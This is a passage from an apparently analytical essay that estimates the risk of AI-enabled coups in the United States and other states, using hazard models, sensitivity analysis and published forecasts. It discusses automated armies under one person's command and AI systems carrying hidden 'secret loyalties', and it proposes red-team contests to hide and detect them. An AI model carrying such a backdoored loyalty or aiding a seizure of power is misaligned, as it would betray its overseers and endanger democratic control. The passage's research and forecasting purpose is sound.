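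The decade also shows that a shared shock need not end democracy in every state it hits. The United States and Germany both suffered a severe depression, and Treisman's V-Dem model put the American hazard of breakdown as high as 1 in 8 a year, yet only German democracy collapsed. This favours assuming that a shared shock endangers both states but that democracy often survives in one of them.

Edelstein, another of the reviewers, raises two problems with using the theory in a forecast. Such shifts are much easier to recognise afterwards than while they are happening. They may also result from domestic change as well as cause it, as when the Soviet Union's internal decline helped end the Cold War. An AI-enabled seizure of power in a leading state could involve domestic change as both cause and result. It would change that state's government, and if the new ruler's AI then pulled ahead, other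 countries might copy the system or have it forced on them.

Past waves of regime change have usually receded. Gunitsky finds that democratic waves end in partial or total rollback. Whether a wave of AI-enabled seizures of power would also recede depends mainly on whether AI lets the new rulers entrench themselves.

### What would make AI a shared shock?

Two states that used the same AI model in their armies would share any hidden loyalty or security flaw in it. The United States and China are unlikely to do this deliberately. Davidson expects governments to withhold their most powerful systems from adversaries, and *China won't win the AI race* reports that China refused Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had lifted its ban, and gave priority to making its own. Both countries could still end up with the same flaw if a model were stolen or openly published. Countries that buy their AI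 from one of the leaders face a greater danger from shared suppliers, much as Latin American countries did from shared lenders.

Rivalry is a more plausible link between the leading states. If each automates its army because the other is doing so, both become vulnerable to a seizure of power at about the same time, and both governments have an excuse to skip safeguards. The forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* predicts that any Chinese lead would be narrow and that both countries would then race recklessly. Such rivalry would raise the risk of a seizure in both states without making one certain in either.

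Forecasters' uncertainty also links the two risks, even if neither country affects the other. Nobody knows yet whether AI can replace the people a usurper needs, and the answer will be much the same in both countries. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it can. Each state would then independently face a 50 percent risk, and otherwise neither would face any. Each state's overall risk is 5 percent, the chance of at least one seizure is 7.5 percent, and the chance of both is 2.5 percent. This is close to the common-shock example, although no single event hits both states. Treating the two risks as independent is therefore hard to defend, even for a forecaster who thinks that coups never spread.

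### When one seizure makes another less likely

A seizure in one leading state could also be a warning to the others. Houle and his co-authors note that the rulers of China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan studied how other autocrats fell and developed better ways to keep power. Legislators and courts could learn in the same way. If an American president used an automated army to ignore the courts, other democracies might quickly divide control of their own military AI. Chinese leaders might also tighten controls on their military AI, but that would protect the Party from challengers and make its leader more secure.

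In the earlier example, with a hazard of 0.01 a year in each state, suppose that the first seizure cuts the other state's hazard by four-fifths. The chance of seizures in both states within five years then falls from 0.24 percent to about 0.05 percent. If the first seizure instead multiplies the other state's hazard by five, the chance rises to 1.1 percent. The chance of at least one seizure is 9.5 percent in all three cases.

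The increase is plausible because a new dictator could frighten a rival state into giving its own leader emergency powers. Davidson thinks a country might become more aggressive after an AI-enabled coup. He argues that competing American companies now sell AI cheaply to the rest of the world, and that many powerful Americans want good relations with other countries. A dictator could overrule those people, force the companies to charge extortionate prices, and use the country's power only for its own interests.

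Which effect is stronger may depend on timing. A warning helps only if the other state has time to act on it, and dividing control of an army's AI could take years. If both states are already rushing to automate their armies, the immediate effect of a seizure in one is more likely to be fear and a faster race in the other. The other state would have much more time to act on the warning if it still relied mostly on human soldiers when the seizure happened.

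## How much does each choice move the final probability?

A forecast for the United States needs a starting hazard h, a multiplier m for the effect of AI, and a window of L years. If the hazard is steady, they combine as

P = 1 − e^(−h · m · L)

P is the chance of a seizure of power given that the window occurs, so a forecast for a calendar date also depends on the chance that the window opens by then. The table runs from Treisman's Polity hazard to his Freedom House hazard, with the corrected American hazard in between.

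| Starting hazard | Multiplier | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 1 | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 0.0004 | 5 | 0.40% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.0004 | 50 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 0.0025 | 1 | 0.50% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 2.5% | 6.1% | 12% |
| 0.0025 | 50 | 22% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.006 | 1 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.006 | 5 | 5.8% | 14% | 26% |
| 0.006 | 50 | 45% | 78% | 95% |

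The starting hazard varies by a factor of 15, the multiplier by 50 and the window by 5, so the cumulative hazard varies by a factor of 3,750. The probability varies less, by a factor of about 1,200 (from 0.08 to 95 percent), because it cannot exceed 100 percent.

Both extremes are hard to defend. The lowest figure is based on the assumptions that AI doesn't change the risk, that American democracy is as safe as it was before its recent decline, and that the window closes within two years. The highest is calculated by multiplying the hazard rate for an event milder than a seizure of power by 50 and keeping it at that level for a decade.

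### Changing one choice at a time

The next table starts from a central case with a hazard of 0.0025, a multiplier of 5 and a five-year window, which gives 6.1 percent. The multiplier is a reference point, not an estimate. It is above the range of 1 to 3 that suits partial automation and below the values that might suit an army under one person's command.

| Choice | Range | Probability at the low end | Probability at the high end |
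|---|---|---|---|
| Starting hazard | 0.0004 to 0.006 | 1.0% | 14% |
| Multiplier | 1 to 50 | 1.2% | 46% |
| Window | 2 to 10 years | 2.5% | 12% |

The multiplier moves the result most, but only because its range is the widest. Doubling any one of the three inputs raises the central estimate from 6.1 to 12 percent. For a forecaster who is sure of the multiplier but unsure of the window, the window matters more.

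### Why the choices interact

Changing one input at a time covers only seven of the 27 combinations in the grid and misses all probabilities above 46 percent. It also doesn't show how the effect of each change depends on the other inputs. In a five-year window, raising the multiplier from 5 to 50 adds 8.5 percentage points if the starting hazard is 0.0004, 40 points if it is 0.0025 and 64 points if it is 0.006. The combined effect of two changes therefore differs from the sum of their separate effects.

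*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the output among them. The usual measures are *Sobol' indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) describes this approach as the recommended practice in sensitivity analysis. The *first-order index* of an input x is

S = Var(E[P | x]) / Var(P)

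Here E[P | x] is the average probability when x is fixed and the other inputs vary. In the grid, the average is 1.7 percent over the nine combinations with a multiplier of 1, 7.7 percent with a multiplier of 5 and 43 percent with a multiplier of 50. The variance of these three averages is 50 percent of the variance in probability across all 27 combinations, so the multiplier's first-order index is 0.50. As *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains, an input's index is also the share of the variance we would expect to remove by learning its true value.

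The *total-order index* also includes the input's interactions with the others. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) interprets it as the share of the variance that would remain if we fixed every other input.

| Choice | First-order index | Total-order index | Share of variance on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting hazard | 17% | 37% | 30% |
| Multiplier | 50% | 74% | 60% |
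| Window | 7% | 16% | 10% |

These figures weight the 27 combinations equally. The first-order indices sum to 75 percent, and interactions account for the other 25 percent. The total-order indices sum to more than 100 percent because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

The last column gives the results for the logarithm of the cumulative hazard instead of the probability. That logarithm is log h + log m + log L, so the interactions disappear. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states that, in general, an input's two indices are equal only if its effect can be separated from the rest by addition. The log scale is useful for explaining why two forecasts differ by a factor of ten. The probability scale is better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because a rise from 5 to 50 percent matters far more for that decision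 than one from 0.1 to 1 percent.

A grid this small needs no simulation. For a larger model, the standard method draws inputs at random and takes N(p + 2) runs, where p is the number of inputs and N is the size of each random sample. With three inputs and a sample size of 1,000, that is 5,000 runs, which is trivial for a formula this simple.

The indices depend on the ranges as much as the simpler table does. Lowering the highest multiplier from 50 to 10 would cut the multiplier's share on the log scale from 60 to 35 percent and make the starting hazard the largest source of uncertainty, at 48 percent.

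The calculation also treats the inputs as independent, which is doubtful for the starting hazard and the multiplier. If the American hazard is low because soldiers refuse illegal orders, then AI that removes their power to refuse should have a large multiplier. Pairing starting hazards of 0.0004, 0.0025 and 0.006 with multipliers of 50, 5 and 1 gives five-year probabilities of 9.5, 6.1 and 3.0 percent, a far narrower range than the 0.20 to 78 percent in the full grid. We can treat the starting hazard and the multiplier as one group, since together they determine the annual hazard during the window. In the grid, this group alone accounts for 84 percent of the variance, the window's length alone for 7 percent, and interactions between the group and the window's length for the other 9 percent.

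### Jumps and single opportunities as separate models

The possible jump in the hazard and the one-shot framing should not enter this formula as extra inputs. The multiplier and the jump both describe what AI does to the hazard, so using both would count the same effect twice. In a one-shot model, the length of the window has no role at all. They are alternative accounts of how the danger works, and a forecaster can give each a weight and average the results:

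P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃, where the weights sum to 1

The table compares the central case with two models described earlier. The jump model gives a 30 percent chance that the hazard rises to 5 percent a year and otherwise keeps it at 0.25 percent. The one-shot model gives a president a 6 percent chance of seizing power and each of two company executives a 2 percent chance. The weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent are only illustrative.

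| Model | Half a year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hazard with a multiplier of 5 | 0.6% | 6.1% | 12% |
| Possible jump | 0.8% | 7.5% | 14% |
| One-shot | 9.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Weighted average (50, 25 and 25 percent) | 2.9% | 7.3% | 12% |

The choice between the steady-risk and one-shot models matters most when the window is very short. For a half-year window, the one-shot model contributes more than four-fifths of the weighted average. Someone who expects a very fast transition should therefore put more effort into choosing between the models than into refining the starting hazard.

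Averaging is right only for competing accounts of the same danger. If the president's route carries a steady risk while the company route is a single opportunity, both dangers exist at once, and averaging them would give a figure lower than the risk from the president alone. A 6.1 percent risk from the president and a 2 percent risk from each of two executives give a total risk of 9.8 percent when combined as separate routes.

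### Reporting a distribution instead of a point

A single number such as 6.1 percent doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are, and it can also be the wrong number. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) is the best-known demonstration. The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars should contain other civilisations, yet we see none. Estimates of how many civilisations exist usually come from the *Drake equation*, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

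"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which we multiply nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range and multiply the results, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. This is because several factors are sometimes low together, a possibility we leave out when we use only the middle values.

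Sandberg and colleagues applied the method to the real equation in two ways. They first drew each factor at random from other scientists' published estimates. This gave an average of 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 100, but 30 percent of the results were below one. They then used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty instead, which gave an average of 27 million and a median of 0.32.

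The first method can't yet be used for AI-enabled coups because it needs many published estimates. Dozens of scientists have published estimates for the Drake equation, but hardly anyone has published a hazard multiplier for AI. A forecaster therefore has to use the second method and justify each distribution.

The same effect appears in the grid, where the answer depends on how we summarise it:

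- The middle value of each input gives 6.1 percent.
- The average value of each input (a hazard of 0.003, a multiplier of 18.7 and a window of 5.7 years) gives 27 percent.
- The average of the 27 probabilities is 17.5 percent, and their median is 5.8 percent.

Acting on the 17.5 percent average means treating all 27 combinations as equally likely, but few people would give a multiplier of 50 the same weight as a multiplier of 1. With weights of 60 percent on a multiplier of 1, 30 percent on 5 and 10 percent on 50, the average falls to 7.6 percent, more than half of which still comes from the multiplier of 50.

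A useful forecast would therefore give both the average probability and the spread. In the unweighted grid, the average is 17.5 percent, but nine of the 27 combinations give 2 percent or less and five give more than 45 percent. All five use a multiplier of 50. For a reader who thinks such a multiplier is impossible, the highest remaining probability is 26 percent.

### Should we average probabilities or log-odds?

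There are two common ways to combine forecasts that disagree. One is to average the probabilities. The other is to convert each probability p into its *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those and convert back. The forum essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with forecasts of 1 and 10 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5 percent, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.2 percent.

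The essay's main argument for averaging probabilities is that it suits someone who has several models and thinks one is roughly right but doesn't know which. This applies to the steady, jump and one-shot models.

Averaging log-odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of 97.5 percent. The same problem could arise in a forecast that divides the future into a seizure by a president, a seizure by a company and no seizure.

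The case for log-odds is stronger when the forecasts come from different people, some of whom may be careless. A commenter on the essay imagines ten people estimating the chance that random numbers win a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The average probability is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look worth buying. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes a milder form of the problem. Random errors tend to push an average probability towards 50 percent, because the scale ends at 0 and 100. If the true risk is 0.2 percent, a forecaster can underestimate it by at most 0.2 points but can overestimate it by 20. The median avoids this problem, and the average of the log-odds arguably does too.

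Another commenter reports that on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, the median and the average of the log-odds have consistently beaten the average probability. This is good evidence about how to pool a crowd's forecasts, although most of those questions have far less extreme probabilities than a coup in the United States. It is little help in deciding how one person should combine models. A forecaster can reasonably average probabilities across their own models and use the median or average log-odds across a group of people, as long as they state which method they used.

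### What do published estimates imply?

In July 2025, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent over 30 years, and thought existing political trends without AI would give around 2 percent. These figures are in the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), the podcast page for the interview, lists his risk estimates for the next 5 and 30 years among the topics, but the transcript contains no 5-year figure.

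When asked about the next five years, he called the question "really tough" and gave a scenario instead of a probability. AI research might be automated in three years, a few people might control superintelligent AI in four, and someone might seize power a year later. He said he would see no risk within five years if AI could not speed up its own development.

Davidson's 2 percent over 30 years corresponds to an annual hazard of 0.0007, the same as Treisman's V-Dem figure. Spread evenly, his 10 percent corresponds to 0.0035 a year, so the implied multiplier is about 5. But Davidson expects the danger to rise, then fall once AI that protects the balance of power runs most institutions. If all the extra risk falls in one five-year window, the multiplier during that window is about 26 and the probability of a seizure within it is 8.5 percent. If he meant the 10 percent to exclude the 2 percent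 he expects without AI, the multiplier would be 32. Both of these multipliers assume that the window is certain to open within 30 years, and they would have to be higher if it might not.

His reasoning fits the jump model better than a steady multiplier, because he described a "phase shift" once AI can fully replace people in the government and army. If that shift raised the hazard to 5 percent a year for five years, his figures would imply about a 37 percent chance that the shift happens.

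Most of the difference between Davidson's estimate and some others could come from the starting hazard. The corrected American hazard of 0.0025 a year gives a 7.2 percent chance of a breakdown over 30 years without AI, more than three times Davidson's 2 percent. A forecaster who accepts that hazard and agrees with Davidson's 10 percent total can attribute only a small part of the total to AI.

Questions on forecasting platforms are mostly about related events. In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?*, the forecast was 2 percent for the United States and 1 percent each for China and the United Kingdom. Over the remaining 14 years, 2 percent corresponds to an annual hazard of 0.0014, or 0.7 percent over five years. That annual hazard is a little over twice the 0.0006 used earlier for American coups alone.

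The question probably leaves out the most likely American route, in which a president removes the limits on the office. Its rules, which a Manifold market of the same name copies, require the military or another part of the state to overthrow the existing authority, and most of 14 named sources to report a successful coup. A Chinese leader who made his own position permanent would not clearly count either, which helps explain why China has a figure of 1 percent even though Davidson thinks it is at very high risk. Fifteen countries have a figure of exactly 1 percent, so forecasters probably did not try hard to tell very low risks apart.

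Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024) drew a forecast of 10 percent from 55 forecasters, with a range from 5 to 26 percent. If one in five companies that became military powers also seized a state, the company route would carry a 2 percent risk over five years, adding 0.004 a year to the hazard. The risk could be higher, because a company with secretly loyal AI in the national army would not need forces of its own.

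| Estimate | Event | Probability | Annual hazard if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, without AI | Coup in the United States within 30 years | About 2% | 0.0007 |
| Davidson, with AI | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | About 10% | 0.0035 |
| Metaculus | Successful coup in the United States before 2040 | 2% | 0.0014 |
| Metaculus | AI company is a military power five years after AGI | 10% | 0.021 |

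Other writers on the subject avoid giving a number. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the world's most pressing and calls some of the mechanisms behind it "decently likely", but its overview gives no probability for the outcome. That outcome, in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future, is also more extreme than anything in the grid. Successfully seizing one government would be only a step towards it.

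There are so few estimates that the ones near 10 percent are weak evidence of agreement. Two of them come from Davidson, who gave 10 percent again a month later, this time without a deadline, and the Metaculus figure is for a different event.

### Does so wide a range make the exercise empty?

A sceptic could say that a method that can produce anything from 0.08 to 95 percent is uninformative. People made the same complaint about the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues quote the historian Steven Dick, who doubted that any other equation in science had produced results eight orders of magnitude apart and thought each scientist brought their own prejudices to this one.

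The charge is partly fair here, since a forecaster can pick a multiplier to suit the conclusion. Expert judgement may also be an unreliable guide to timing. In a survey cited by the 80,000 Hours profile, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but their 50 percent date for automating all occupations was 2116.

Sandberg and colleagues reply that an equation can be very valuable for showing how far estimates diverge, and that the published answers to the Drake equation were too close together given how little scientists know. Refusing to calculate would not reduce the uncertainty about AI-enabled coups, and a government that spends nothing on prevention is still acting as if the risk were low. The astronomer Jill Tarter called the Drake equation "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". The grid can similarly help two people who forecast 1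 and 46 percent find out whether they disagree about American democracy, AI or the length of the transition.

Learning the multiplier's exact value would remove about half of the variance in the grid's probabilities, while learning the exact length of the window would remove only about 7 percent. If researchers could rule out multipliers above 5, the average probability over the remaining combinations would fall from 17.5 to 4.7 percent. If they found that the multiplier was 50, the average would rise to 43 percent.

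Some of this research is possible before anyone attempts a seizure. In the July interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson proposed contests in which one team tries to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system and another tries to find it. The organisers could vary how much of the development process the hiding team controls and how much of the training data the searching team sees. If the hiding team usually won even under close inspection, that would strengthen the case for a large multiplier on the company route. Davidson also suggested tracking how much of the government and army is run by AI, how strong the safeguards against illegal orders are, and how far the leading companies' systems are ahead of everyone else's.

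Research on an input with a high Sobol' index may still fail. The contests would measure only one part of the multiplier, the chance that a particular kind of plot works, and would provide little evidence about how many people would try. The index also does not identify the best way to reduce the risk. Halving the length of the window would lower the central estimate from 6.1 to 3.1 percent, the same as halving the multiplier, even though uncertainty about the window contributes much less to the spread than uncertainty about the multiplier. Governments should therefore choose safeguards by how much each would lower the hazard or shorten the window, and at what cost.
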